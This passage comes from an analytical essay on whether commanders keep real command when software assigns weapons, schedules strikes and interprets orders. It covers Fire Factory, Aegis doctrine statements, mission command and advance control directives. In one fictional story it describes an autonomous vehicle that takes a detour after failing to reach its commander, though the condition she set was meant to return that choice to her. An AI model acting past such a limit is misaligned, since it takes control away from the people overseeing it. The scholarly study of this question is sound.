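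They also think that some unorthodox plans may have a lower estimated probability of success than traditional tactics but work better in practice, because the enemy would not expect them. A program that ranks plans by estimated success alone will discard these plans, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give surprise.

### What approximate methods leave open

With identical drones, taking the largest available gain each time produces the best plan, but this shortcut can fail badly when the units differ. Suppose a force has one missile and one drone to send against a radar worth 10 points and a battery worth 8. The missile has a 0.9 chance of destroying the radar and a 0.8 chance against the battery, while the drone has a 0.8 chance against the radar but only 0.2 against the battery. The largest single gain comes from sending the missile to the radar, which leaves the drone to attack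 the battery. That plan gains an expected 10.6 points, while sending the drone to the radar and the missile to the battery gains 14.4.

Checking every possibility soon becomes impractical. There are about 10²⁶ ways to assign twenty different weapons to twenty targets, even if no weapon can be held back. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) credits Lloyd and Witsenhausen with proving that the problem is NP-complete. This means that no known method solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The paper also gives a method that gets as close to the best answer as the user likes in reasonable time, but the guarantee holds only when the number of targets is fixed. Exact methods can often rule out huge groups of plans without checking each one, though they may not finish in time for a battle.

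The problem typically needs a solution within a few seconds, according to *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025). The paper tests an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with many candidate plans, keeps the better ones, combines and alters them, and repeats. Researchers are still proposing new methods, including one in *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) for several agents that must limit their communication. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) applies large language models to a version of the problem in which the situation changes over time.

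With an approximate method, the choice depends partly on details of the program, such as where the search starts, when it stops and how it breaks ties. In the four-drone example, moving one drone from the missile battery to the command post leaves 8 points instead of 7.5. That is less than 7 percent worse, so a program guaranteed only to come within 10 percent of the best score could return it. Despite the small difference in score, the enemy may see an attack on a command post quite differently from a second drone sent at a missile battery, and neither the commander nor the analysts would have asked for that attack.

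This is a weak form of choice, since the program has no view about command posts and another run might leave the post alone. A tired staff officer also settles for a plan that is good enough. Still, the commander's values do not fully determine the plan. They determine which plans score well, but the search method can determine which of those she sees.

### Order, reserves and lost options

The formula above treats all the attacks as simultaneous, but in a real plan some actions must wait for others, as when a force has to blind a radar before sending aircraft past it. Many actions must also happen within a time window, because a launcher may stay in the open for twenty minutes or a drone may have only enough fuel to wait for ten. A scheduling program searches for start times that meet these limits, then chooses among them by some measure, such as the earliest finish.

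The order of attacks can change the targets as well as the timing. Suppose the battery relies on the radar, so that destroying the radar raises a drone's chance of destroying the battery from 0.5 to 0.8. Two drones attack the radar first and destroy it. One of the two remaining drones should then attack the battery, where it adds 6.4 points. The other should attack the command post, where it adds 1.5 points, compared with 1.28 at the battery. The post's value is still 3 and a drone's chance of destroying it is still 0.5, so it becomes a target because the radar was attacked first.

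Whether to keep a reserve also depends on an estimate of how fast the enemy will move. Using the original chances, suppose that the force sends one drone to the radar and one to the battery, looks at the results, and then sends the other two wherever they will do most good. The surviving value falls from 7.5 to about 5.8 points, because the force no longer wastes drones on targets that are already destroyed. But this assumes that the targets stay where they are. If a surviving radar or battery would drive away before the second strike, the same plan leaves 9.75 points, and attacking with everything at once is better. The two plans are equally good when the chance of escape is about 43 percent.

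Even this calculation counts only one benefit of a reserve, a second chance at listed targets. Commanders also keep reserves for unforeseen events, which the formula leaves out. If a program scores each plan only to the end of a three-hour turn, a drone that is still available afterwards adds nothing to the score, so the program will use it up for a fraction of a point. The program might keep the same drone if it scored plans over three days.

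Early steps also restrict later ones. An aircraft carrying bombs for a bunker may be of little use against a ship that appears later. Under US doctrine on air operations, anyone redirecting an aircraft should make sure that it has the right weapons and fuses for the new target. A program that sets the bomb loads at dawn therefore partly determines what the commander can do at noon. Clark and colleagues include keeping choices open, or "maximize optionality", among their design principles. A scheduler could score plans higher for leaving more options open, but someone would have to say how much an unused option is worth compared with a destroyed radar.

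The enemy will also draw conclusions from the order of events. An attack on a radar suggests that aircraft may follow. An early attack on a command post may look like an attempt to cut leaders off from their forces, and could push them to act while they still can. Clark and colleagues worry that today's large force packages could escalate a confrontation unduly, and think that smaller units would let commanders match the force more closely to the task. But their core measures of success are how many distinct dilemmas a force presents to the enemy and how quickly it does so. They also want the enemy to be confused about US objectives. A scheduler designed around those measures would assign no value to a pause that allowed the enemy to back down.

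*The Autonomous Conductor?* (2026), from the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, argues that faster targeting can increase the risk of inadvertent escalation, especially in ambiguous crises, because people have less time to verify what is happening. This argument concerns what could happen and is not evidence from a particular incident. Speed can also reduce the risk, for instance if a quick defence removes the need for a larger retaliation. A commander who wants to send a signal needs to control the timing, whether that means acting quickly or slowly.

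### Which choices doctrine reserves to commanders

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Air Operations* (2019) sets out who allocates aircraft when the US services pool them. The joint force commander, who leads the whole force, decides how much of the air effort, by percentage or priority, goes to each objective or kind of operation over a given period. This is called the air apportionment decision. The air component commander recommends the shares after consulting the other component commanders. Once the joint force commander approves them, the air component commander translates them into numbers of sorties (flights by one aircraft) for each type of aircraft.

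The joint force commander or a designated representative approves the prioritized target list. Planners normally draw a "cut line" on the draft list to show which targets the available aircraft will probably reach. Staff estimate the probability that each weapon will have the desired effect, consider collateral damage, and match aircraft to targets. The resulting order normally covers 24 hours of flying and takes 72 to 96 hours to plan.

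In terms of the formula, commanders approve the priorities and the broad division of effort, while staff supply the chances of success and work out most of the assignments. This helps the defenders of machine control, because software that calculates the assignments would take over work that doctrine never expected the commander to do personally.

Apportionment is different, because the commander can use it to overrule the formula. Suppose the joint force commander gives a quarter of the effort to the enemy's command network. One of the four drones must then attack the post, and the best plan leaves 8 points instead of 7.5. This makes the plan worse by the program's measure, but she may have reasons that the values leave out, and doctrine makes the decision hers. Clark and colleagues describe no separate apportionment step, so in their design the division of effort results from the program's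 plan. She can still reject the plan, but she would be reacting to a division that joint force commanders now decide beforehand.

The present system gives a commander less control than the word "decision" suggests. An article published by the Marine Corps Association criticizes Marine doctrine for recommending that aircraft be apportioned among six functions of aviation, and proposes apportioning them by objective instead. A commander who assigns a percentage of aircraft to each function has said little about what the aircraft are supposed to achieve, and staff already decide much of that.

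Doctrine is more definite about timing. Land and maritime commanders have authority within their own areas of operations to designate the "target priority, effects, and timing of fires" for attacks on enemy forces and supplies that have not yet reached the battle. For the overall air campaign, planners use sequence and phasing to distinguish courses of action. The air component commander selects one, and the joint force commander approves it. Planners may also prepare branches and sequels, which are alternative and follow-on plans, in case the enemy reacts.

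Once the aircraft are flying, someone with authority still has to approve a change of target. The air component commander can redirect aircraft that the services have made available for joint use, and may delegate this to mission commanders on the ground or in the air. Other aircraft appear in the daily order only for coordination, and redirecting them requires approval from their own component commander or the joint force commander. Mosaic units that recombine during a task would often have nobody in this role. Doctrine describes delegation to a mission commander who can look at the new situation, which differs from delegating the decision in advance through the task order, as a defender could argue happens here. The conflict with doctrine is therefore greater during execution than during planning.

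The airspace control authority, the officer responsible for running the airspace, is a better precedent for the defenders and appears in the same publication. Every flight must follow this officer's plans and orders, yet the Joint Chiefs of Staff state that these do not imply "any level of command authority over any air assets". The officer also cannot approve or disapprove combat operations. An officer can therefore control where and when aircraft fly without commanding them. The precedent fits a scheduler that stops drones from colliding, but it fits less well when the scheduler decides which attack happens first, because the order of attacks can determine whether another one happens at all.

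### Fire Factory

Israel has reportedly used a program called Fire Factory to help assemble air raids. Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023) describes it alongside a separate system that recommends targets. Fire Factory uses data about targets the military has already approved to calculate munition loads, then prioritizes thousands of targets, assigns them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. The version of the report in The Japan Times (2023) cites an Israeli military official as saying that human operators vet and approve both the individual targets and the raid plans. Ynet's *IDF uses AI in airstrikes, report* adds that the program draws on data from previous attacks.

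The legal journal *JUSTICE*, however, describes Fire Factory as a system that analyses data and proposes potential targets, which would mean it helps choose what to attack as well as how. Bloomberg's account is more specific and separates the two systems, so the journal may have treated them as one, but there is too little public evidence to be sure.

Even on Bloomberg's account, Fire Factory ranks approved targets as well as assigning aircraft to them. Approving a target permits an attack on it but doesn't set its priority. If there are more approved targets than aircraft, the priorities determine which ones the force attacks today, and US doctrine has a commander approve those priorities. Israeli commanders may well set the rules that the program uses to rank targets, but the reports don't say whether they do, or what quantity the program maximizes. Its munition loads also matter because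 they limit where a commander can send an aircraft later.

It is unclear whether Israel still uses Fire Factory. In Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield*, published during the 2026 war with Iran, a senior military official says that AI in command-and-control systems is helping the air force plan and coordinate strikes in Iran and Lebanon. The official credits automated tools that can synchronize hundreds of actions at once, and says that operations on this scale would have been impossible a few years or even months earlier. An Arabic-language Al Jazeera article from April 2026 relays a report in the Israeli newspaper Haaretz about an "operational information factory" that helps to plan attacks. A military expert quoted by Al Jazeera says that the AI's essential role is to fill gaps in data, rather than to plan independently. Neither account names Fire Factory, but its function has evidently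 survived and grown. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the US Maven system also helps to choose weapons.

### Whether allocation is only arithmetic

Defenders of machine control can argue that once the commander has set the values, the software only has to calculate the rest. An engineer who tells a general that a bridge will not hold tanks may change an army's whole route without taking command. Similarly, if the chance of destroying the command post really is 0.7, a commander who wants to remove as much enemy value as possible should want the new plan. Correcting the estimate only helps her achieve her aims, unlike raising the post's value, which changes them.

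I think this reply is right about estimates, as long as they are reasonably accurate and somebody can challenge them.

No measurement can establish the program's other inputs, such as how many points a drone is worth, how far ahead to count or how much credit to give for surprise. These are preferences about risk and time, like the ones commanders express when they choose a reserve or a main effort. If the designers fix them as default settings, part of the commander's judgment comes from people she may never have met. Somebody also has to write the rule that converts the "acceptable risk" in a task order into a number before it can affect an assignment.

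When a commander expresses priorities only as a ranking, the software lacks the values it needs to choose targets. Ranking the radar first, the battery second and the post third fits values of 10, 8 and 3, but it fits 10, 8 and 5 equally well, and only the second set leads to an attack on the post. Commanders might also be unable to state such numbers fully if asked. A program that receives only the ranking needs a rule for spacing the values, and whoever writes that rule influences the choice of targets.

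Human staffs have always influenced the commander's plan through choices like these, so that influence alone is not an objection to software. But software may make the influence harder for her to notice. In the doctrinal process, liaison officers from the components should be ready to justify their target nominations, and a revised estimate that moves a target above the cut line could prompt an argument. When a program produces the whole plan in seconds, the same revision appears only as a slightly different plan.

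Project Ploughshares describes a commander who is nominally in charge but works within "increasingly machine-shaped parameters". In the assignment problem, people choose many of those parameters, including the price of a drone and the planning horizon. The program contributes most to the result when a trained model produces the estimates or an approximate search selects one of several nearly equal plans. Either can determine whether a particular target is attacked, though neither amounts to setting the aim of the operation.

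Designers could reduce the problem by having the program show what would change its answer. In the example, it would show the commander that it would order an attack on the post if the post's value exceeded 4 or the chance of destroying it exceeded about 0.67. She could then decide the marginal case herself, or ask where the 0.5 came from. With hundreds of targets, there would be too many thresholds to read, so the program would have to show only the few that mattered most, and somebody would again have to choose the rule for selecting them.

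## Commanding through objectives, constraints and rules of engagement

When critics worry about what the software does between the task order and the strike, defenders of machine control reply that commanders have never picked every unit, route and minute themselves. A commander decides what the operation is for, which forces to use, how much risk to accept and what to forbid, and other people work out the rest. In the mosaic design, she makes these decisions before the program runs, and she can revise them or stop if she dislikes the plans. On this view, a missing priority or a drone assigned the wrong value is a fault in the instructions, which she can correct, and she remains in command throughout.

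Defenders can add that commanders have long chosen among plans that their staffs wrote, often without knowing exactly how the staff arrived at them. If writing plans amounts to command, staff officers have been commanding armies for two centuries. Most people would reject that conclusion, so they should also reject the claim that software commands by writing plans.

### The staff comparison

Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, write that military decisions have become too complex for one person to understand quickly and accurately. Commanders therefore rely heavily on staff to process information, analyse it and recommend what to do.

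Staffs may sometimes command. From 1916 to 1918, Erich Ludendorff was formally the deputy of Paul von Hindenburg, the chief of the German general staff, yet many historians think Ludendorff ran the German war effort. People who argue that "if the software commands, staffs did too" may have to accept that some staffs did. Other staffs presumably only supported their commanders because of how they worked with them, so the comparison helps the argument only if software works with commanders in a similar way.

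Staff officers share a sense of what their commander wants. They went to the same schools, work in the same headquarters and have heard her talk about the campaign. If she tells them to secure a bridge, they know without asking that she wants it left standing. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) think a soldier could express intent to an autonomous swarm, but only if the algorithm had the same contextual reference points as the soldier. They want the Army to build an inventory of such references as data. They favour using AI in this way, so their condition is hard to dismiss as hostility to the technology.

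Commanders can also question people. Madison and colleagues describe the US Army's formal procedures for this. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back brief, they explain in detail how they will carry out their tasks, including routes, risks and any extra resources they need. A program can produce a back brief too, but it may be weaker evidence that the order has been understood. People who have misunderstood an order tend to get something wrong when they put it in their own words, but a program that copies the order into a summary will restate it correctly even if its route planner isn't following it. A good staff officer also raises problems that nobody asked about, whereas a conventional planning program checks only for problems its designers anticipated.

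Discipline is harder to compare between officers and programs. An officer who conceals a risk can lose her post, and an army can withdraw or retrain a faulty program. Retraining may improve future advice at least as well as disciplining an officer does, but it doesn't make anybody answer for the bad advice, which may also be a purpose of discipline.

Staff officers get tired, protect their careers and tell commanders what they want to hear, and software may lack these weaknesses. But separate staffs usually make different mistakes, while ten copies of one program might all misjudge the same road on the same morning. The Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* raises the possibility that if commanders at every level rely on AI, the army will have centralized command after all, "within an imperfect model".

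The staff comparison therefore shows that writing the plan does not by itself amount to command. It is less reassuring about a particular program, because a program can be much harder for a commander to question than her staff.

### Weights, limits and conditions

A commander's instructions must take a definite form before a program can use them. Hepworth and colleagues tell a fictional story that includes the main forms. A soldier needs urgent surgery, enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, and the commander sends the casualty to hospital in an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers the commander three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one and a slow, well-hidden one. She picks the partly covered route, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed within the allowable time, and asks it to notify her, with a recommendation, if a deviation adds more than 5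 percent to the journey.

To see what the program does with these instructions, suppose that the open route takes 40 minutes with a 30 percent chance of detection, the partly covered one 60 minutes with 15 percent, and the hidden one 100 minutes with 5 percent. The program could score each route as

$$\text{score} = T + wD$$

where $T$ is the time in minutes, $D$ is the chance of detection in percentage points, and a lower score is better. The weight $w$ is the number of extra minutes she would accept to reduce the chance of detection by one point. The open route wins if $w$ is below about 1.3, the partly covered route wins between 1.3 and 4, and the hidden route wins above 4. "Concealment before speed" could mean a weight of 2 or a weight of 10, and these lead to different routes.

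| Instruction | Form in the program | What somebody still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Put concealment before speed | A weight in the objective function | How many minutes a given reduction in risk is worth |
| Arrive within 90 minutes | A hard constraint | What to do if no route qualifies |
| Tell me if the journey grows by more than 5 percent | A condition that returns the decision to a person | What to do if she doesn't answer |

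A hard constraint removes options without weighing them. The 90-minute limit eliminates the hidden route whatever the weight, and it would also eliminate a perfectly safe route that took 91 minutes. Hard constraints suit rules of engagement because a commander who forbids attacks on hospitals does not want the program to trade a hospital for a valuable enough radar. But the constraint protects only buildings that the program identifies as hospitals. In 2015, US forces in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed 42 people in a Doctors Without Borders hospital that they had mistaken for a Taliban target. Madison and colleagues attribute the mistake to inadequate intelligence and poor communication, and say that the forces did not follow their rules of engagement correctly. Software with the same wrong information might have followed the rules more reliably and still attacked the hospital.

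In the story, the vehicle must return the decision to the commander if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway through and approves. Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative one would expect from a good human subordinate, and with a casualty on board it was probably the right choice. But the limit was meant to bring the commander into the decision, and she approved the detour only after the vehicle had started it.

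Every such condition needs a default for when nobody answers, and the choice of default can matter more than the condition. For weapons, US policy has favoured stopping. Work (2021) explains in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that a weapon that cannot finish an attack within the intended time must break it off or "seek additional human operator input". But patients could die if an autonomous ambulance stopped whenever it lost its radio link. A mosaic force would therefore need many different defaults, and a commander who has not set them relies on those chosen by the software's designers.

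### Aegis and command by rule

Naval officers have used rules to command fast automated weapons for decades. Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, tracks aircraft, ships and missiles and directs the ship's weapons against them. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as an automated command-and-control system and calls the program at its core the "command and decision element". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) counts Aegis among systems that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person triggering each shot.

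Crews define those conditions with doctrine statements, which are conditional rules that they enter before a fight. "Doctrine" here means computer settings, not official publications. An invented example is a rule to fire two missiles at any object that approaches from the west at twice the speed of sound, below 100 metres, without identifying itself as friendly. In Aegis, doctrine governs the ship's automated responses, according to NDIA, a US defence industry association. The Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for manuals on ship combat systems, requires the manuals to explain how people can manually insert doctrine to adjust and select automated reactions, and to help combat system personnel develop doctrine for their ship. The crew therefore has a large part in writing the rules, unlike the mosaic commander, who receives an auction procedure that somebody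 else wrote.

Captains can also choose how much the system does by itself. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, classifies Aegis as a human-supervised autonomous system. Its automatic mode is for raids too large for people to handle, and operators can override it or quickly take back control, for instance when friendly aircraft are nearby. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, imagines a destroyer in the South China Sea whose captain has followed peacetime practice and set Aegis to require permission before firing. Missiles appear, the crew has only seconds to respond and reacts too slowly, and the ship is hit. Montgomery, a US Navy officer, wants the military to trust such systems more. Her scenario cannot show how often waiting for permission would lead to the loss of a ship, and an automatic mode could also fire at the wrong aircraft. But the scenario does show that the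 captain made the important decision before the missiles appeared. Setting the conditions for starting and ending an automated process is an act of command by Pigeau and McCann's definition.

Captains command people in much the same way. *Battle Orders*, a guide for naval captains, advises them to decide how freely the officer directing the fight may release weapons, and recommends engagement criteria and pre-planned responses. The captain is still in command when that officer fires because the criteria are met. Putting some of those criteria into a computer does not obviously change who commands, so Aegis is probably the best precedent the defenders have.

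However, defending a ship from missiles is unusually easy to describe in a rule. In wartime, almost anything flying fast and low towards a warship is a threat, and the captain nearly always wants to stop it. Other weapons in Work's history show how much depends on the surroundings. CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy introduced in 1979, released a torpedo when it detected a hostile submarine. It ignored surface ships, no civilian objects operated at its depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. LOCAAS, a small flying weapon, could search 62 square miles of land for missile launchers that matched a stored library of targets. It passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially when it searched larger areas or for longer.

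A doctrine statement also specifies the action, so a captain who reads "fire two missiles at any object that meets these conditions" knows what the ship will do. A mosaic task order specifies a result, such as cutting a road by dusk, and leaves the program to find the action. The commander can fully understand her order without knowing what actions it will lead to. Aegis is therefore better evidence that people can command through rules than that they can command through objectives.

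US policy on autonomous weapons may not cover the software that pursues those objectives. Directive 3000.09, reproduced in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But it does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a program that assigns forces but does not fire weapons could fall outside it, even if its plan leaves the people who fire with little to decide.

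### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay give the defenders' division of labour an economic basis. Their *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) argues that machine learning makes prediction cheaper and so makes good data and clear judgment more valuable. It concludes that relying more on AI will make people more important in war. Their earlier *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) defines prediction as filling in missing information and judgment as deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Commanders exercise judgment above all when they define the "utility function", which in war means setting the objectives and the limits, or rules of engagement. This is very close to the mosaic commander's job.

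The 2020 essay also explains when people can exercise judgment in advance. If they can define exactly which conditions call for which action, one decision can cover many cases, and authority tends to concentrate at the top. Otherwise, someone has to judge each case as it arises, and decisions spread to junior personnel. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and goals are well defined, as in logistics. Where goals are clear but data are poor, machines can make targeting errors. Planning usually offers plenty of data but requires difficult judgments, so people have to guide and check the machines. People keep the advantage in strategy and command, where data are poor and judgments are difficult.

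This theory helps the defenders less than it first appears to. The mosaic commander sets priorities and limits for several hours, during which units may recombine without her. If judgment in war is usually hard to write down in advance, she would have to intervene much more often than the design provides for. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect a clever enemy to respond to good predictions by changing the problem, which would make her instructions outdated sooner. Their argument gives militaries a reason to keep people in command, but it does not show that people would be in command of a mosaic force.

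Hunter and Bowen (2024) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that war demands abduction, which is reasoning from incomplete evidence to the most plausible explanation. Machine learning relies on induction, or generalizing from past cases. Suppose an enemy column halts in front of an intact bridge. Past columns mostly halted to refuel, so induction suggests this one is refuelling too. An officer who noticed that the villagers left that morning might suspect the enemy has mined the bridge. Hunter and Bowen think more data or computing power cannot turn induction into abduction, so AI will remain of limited use in command.

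Later systems have made this argument look weaker. Hunter and Bowen submitted their article on 3 November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT was released. Language models now routinely suggest explanations for puzzling facts, including explanations that nobody listed for them. They also write plans. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates multiple courses of action. Learning from past examples does not seem to prevent a system from proposing a new hypothesis, and officers' hunches also come largely from experience. Hunter and Bowen could reply that a language model only imitates the explanations in its training data. But a commander mainly needs to know whether the explanations are right, and there is little public evidence about how often they are right in real battles.

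Newer systems also make Goldfarb and Lindsay's division between prediction and judgment harder to maintain. A language model can draft rules of engagement or suggest what value to assign a radar. It may do this badly, and commanders can reject its suggestions, but technical limits no longer guarantee that people will make these judgments. Militaries that want people to set the values will have to require it. Goldfarb and Lindsay's warnings about unreliable data remain more applicable, since even a more capable model depends on sensor data that the enemy can restrict.

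In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) expects any military that keeps people in the loop, or even in a supervisory role, to lose once AI matches people at every cognitive task, which he thinks will happen by 2035 at the latest. His evidence from current systems mostly concerns speed, such as reports that software has made US targeting many times faster, and speed alone does not show that the targets are well chosen. Still, his forecast matters for the defenders' reply because he also thinks commander's intent will become decisive. If nobody can intervene during a battle, people can command it only through what they decided beforehand.

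### Writing intent in advance

Devitt (2023) proposes that people deliberate in advance, with expert advice, and record their decisions in an "advance control directive". Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. A commander facing a very fast attack is in a similar position, because people cannot deliberate carefully at machine speed.

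Before signing a directive, the decision-makers would work with the system in development, simulations, exercises and trials, until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets and that people would be accountable for using it. In simulations, they could slow down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds and examine each decision, or speed up an underwater drone's long, uneventful patrol. For a swarm, they could study the results of many fast simulated runs. Devitt proposes this method but does not specify the legal requirements, prohibitions or operational limits that a particular directive would need.

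The medical comparison supports the idea that a decision can still be a person's own after she has lost the ability to make it, but it is weaker in other respects. Patients make decisions about their own bodies, while a commander authorises force against other people. A commander's directive, unlike a patient's, also faces an enemy who would look for gaps in it. When a patient's directive does not quite fit the case, doctors and relatives interpret it. In a fast battle, the program would have to interpret the directive that is supposed to limit it. Devitt's preparation could reduce the number of surprises, but it would not determine how the program should handle the rest.

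In *Losing the Loop* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University propose building intent into the software, an approach they call Synthesized Command and Control. They object to relying on a person's final approval because, by then, algorithms may have positioned the forces and prioritized the targets in ways that restrict that person's choice. Their approach includes mandatory human checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds, transparent outputs and decision logs that others can audit.

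They add a mathematical model in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*. It treats the system's behaviour as a spectrum, $A(f)$, much as an engineer divides a sound into low and high notes. Low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, $W(f)$, sets how strongly each part of the spectrum affects what the system does, depending on the mission's priorities, the acceptable risk and the situation. Applying the weights gives the system's actual behaviour, $S(f)$. In signal processing, the usual way to write this would be

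$$S(f) = W(f)\,A(f)$$

If the weight is 1 at low frequencies and 0.3 at high frequencies, the slow part of the behaviour is unchanged and the fast part falls to 30 percent of its original strength. The bass and treble controls on a stereo do the same thing to music.

An engineer can test a stereo because frequency has a unit and a microphone can measure loudness. Annett and Giordano do not say what unit their frequency has or how to measure the strength of a behaviour. Someone could record how often a drone changes course, and the model would then predict that lower weights at high frequencies produce fewer sudden turns. That would test the model, but it would reveal little about whether the drone was doing what the commander wanted. They also define $S(f)$ inconsistently. The main text defines it as the behaviour that results from the weighting, but the caption to their diagram defines it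 as the supervisory constraints, which would presumably be an input.

Even with better definitions, the speed of a behaviour is a poor guide to whether it needs limiting. An attack on a hospital may take a second, but a commander wants to forbid it. Reducing a single missile launch to 30 percent of its strength also has no clear meaning. A program's choice of targets could drift from the commander's intent over several weeks, and the model tends to preserve such low-frequency changes. Annett and Giordano are also exploring fuzzy logic, which represents degrees between yes and no. It could help with preferences such as caution but would not help much with prohibitions.

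INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* usefully suggests that anyone describing an autonomous system should state which functions are autonomous, the limits of each, and how the constraints will work in practice. The spectrum model does not do this. The checkpoints in *Losing the Loop* come closer, because once somebody has defined a threshold, an inspector could check whether the program stopped there and who allowed it to continue.

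### Where orders run out

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing the more familiar "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They think that requiring a person to supervise a machine and be able to interrupt it wastes much of the benefit of autonomy. Instead, a commander would delegate authority to the machine within the limits of her intent, as she does with human subordinates under mission command. They then present ratings, which they credit to a 2020 work by Bunker, of how well machines can satisfy the principles of mission command.

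| Principle | Can machines meet it? |
|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no |
| Mission orders | Yes and no |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no |
| Risk acceptance | Yes |
| Competence | Yes |

Trust fails because it has to be mutual, and a machine does not trust its commander even if she has confidence in it. The "yes" for risk acceptance is doubtful. Hepworth and colleagues justify it by saying that machines can quantify risk and choose a course of action, but calculating a risk is different from accepting it. In their own story, the commander accepts the risk to the casualty. The four mixed ratings depend on context, and they cover most of what a program would need to act well when its orders do not fit the situation.

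Orders often don't fit the situation because nobody can list everything that matters. A human subordinate fills the gaps with common sense and knowledge of the commander, while a program uses defaults. Rules can also conflict. Montgomery describes operators who may have to choose between their duty to distinguish combatants from civilians and their right to defend themselves. In software, one doctrine statement might order the ship to fire at fast, low objects while another prohibits firing into an airliner corridor. If an object meets both descriptions, the program needs a rule for which statement takes precedence. When no plan satisfies all the constraints, a program can return nothing or relax one. To relax one, it needs a ranking of the commander's rules, which she may never have given.

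Designers also have to replace aims with things that a program can measure. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because its reward function gives too much weight to familiar data, though the soldiers might conclude that it has grown fond of him. This mistake is harmless, but a program that scored radars as destroyed when they stopped transmitting could do more damage, since it would send aircraft past radars that the enemy had only switched off.

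Proportionality is a particularly difficult case. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, but there is no agreed formula for comparing the two. If designers set a fixed ceiling of, say, two expected civilian deaths per strike, the program would allow a strike expected to kill two civilians for a trivial gain and reject one expected to kill three but end the battle. Designers could avoid this problem by having the program weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, but somebody would have to state how much military value equals a civilian life. Human decisions on proportionality are also inconsistent, and an explicit number would at least be open to criticism. However, whoever chose the number would be making a judgment that the law leaves to people considering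 a particular attack.

A plan can also meet every stated limit and still defeat the commander's purpose. Suppose an enemy garrison holds a port where relief ships need to dock within a week. The commander wants the garrison to run short of supplies and withdraw along the coast road without a fight. She orders the program to stop supplies from reaching the port after dusk. Its plan must cause no expected civilian deaths, strike nothing within 500 metres of the hospital, leave the docks intact and lose no more than two drones. The program finds three plans that meet all these limits.

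| Plan | Chance of stopping the supplies | Expected drone losses |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the road and attack supply trucks | 0.80 | 1.5 |
| Destroy a fuel depot inland | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Destroy the coast road bridge while it is empty | 0.97 | 0.2 |

The bridge plan is best on both measures, the estimates are accurate, and the program follows every rule. But the bridge is the garrison's only way out. Once it falls, the garrison cannot withdraw and prepares to fight in the streets, and the relief ships cannot dock.

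The commander could add a rule protecting the bridge, but the program might then destroy the road a mile further on. A rule to leave the garrison a way out would be better, though the program would need information on which routes the garrison's soldiers could and would use. She could also make the garrison's withdrawal part of the objective. The program would then have to predict how the garrison's leader would react to hunger, isolation and air attacks, with few comparable cases to learn from. Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect people to do better than machines under those conditions.

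A defender could fairly say that the order was bad and that a human captain given the same limits might also have destroyed the bridge. Armies deal with this by telling subordinates the purpose as well as the task. Jensen and Kwon want soldiers to do the same with algorithms, and a program that includes a language model might well infer that a garrison needs a road to leave. It could then reject the bridge plan even though it satisfied the order as written.

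But a program that did this would be interpreting an order and adapting it to the situation. Pigeau and McCann use that test to distinguish a platoon commander who commands from one who merely passes orders on. Hepworth and colleagues seem willing to accept this. In their model, a machine that receives a mission can divide it into parts and delegate them to other machines. The human commander still sets the purpose, so she remains in command of the operation as a whole. Yet the better the software is at correcting her incomplete orders, the more it does the work of a subordinate commander. A program that reported the problem with the bridge and waited for her answer would leave that decision with her, provided it could reach her and she had time to think.

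## What approval and veto achieve in practice

Many defences of machine control rest on the commander's approval. However the software produced the plan, nothing happens until she agrees to it, and she can always refuse. How much this protects her command depends on what alternatives she has and what she would need to carry them out.

| Response to a proposal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accept it | A few seconds |
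| Choose among several | Time to compare them, information about how they differ, and plans that really do differ |
| Amend it | Knowledge of which parts depend on each other, and time to recheck the result |
| Reject it | A reason to think the plan is bad, and a tolerable fallback |
| Replace it | A staff that can still plan, current information about the units, and perhaps hours |

Acceptance is the only response that requires no understanding of the plan, so a commander's approval is weak evidence that she judged it. In the port example, the commander would reject the attack on the bridge only if she noticed that the garrison needed the bridge to leave. She could not have learned this from the program's figures for success and losses.

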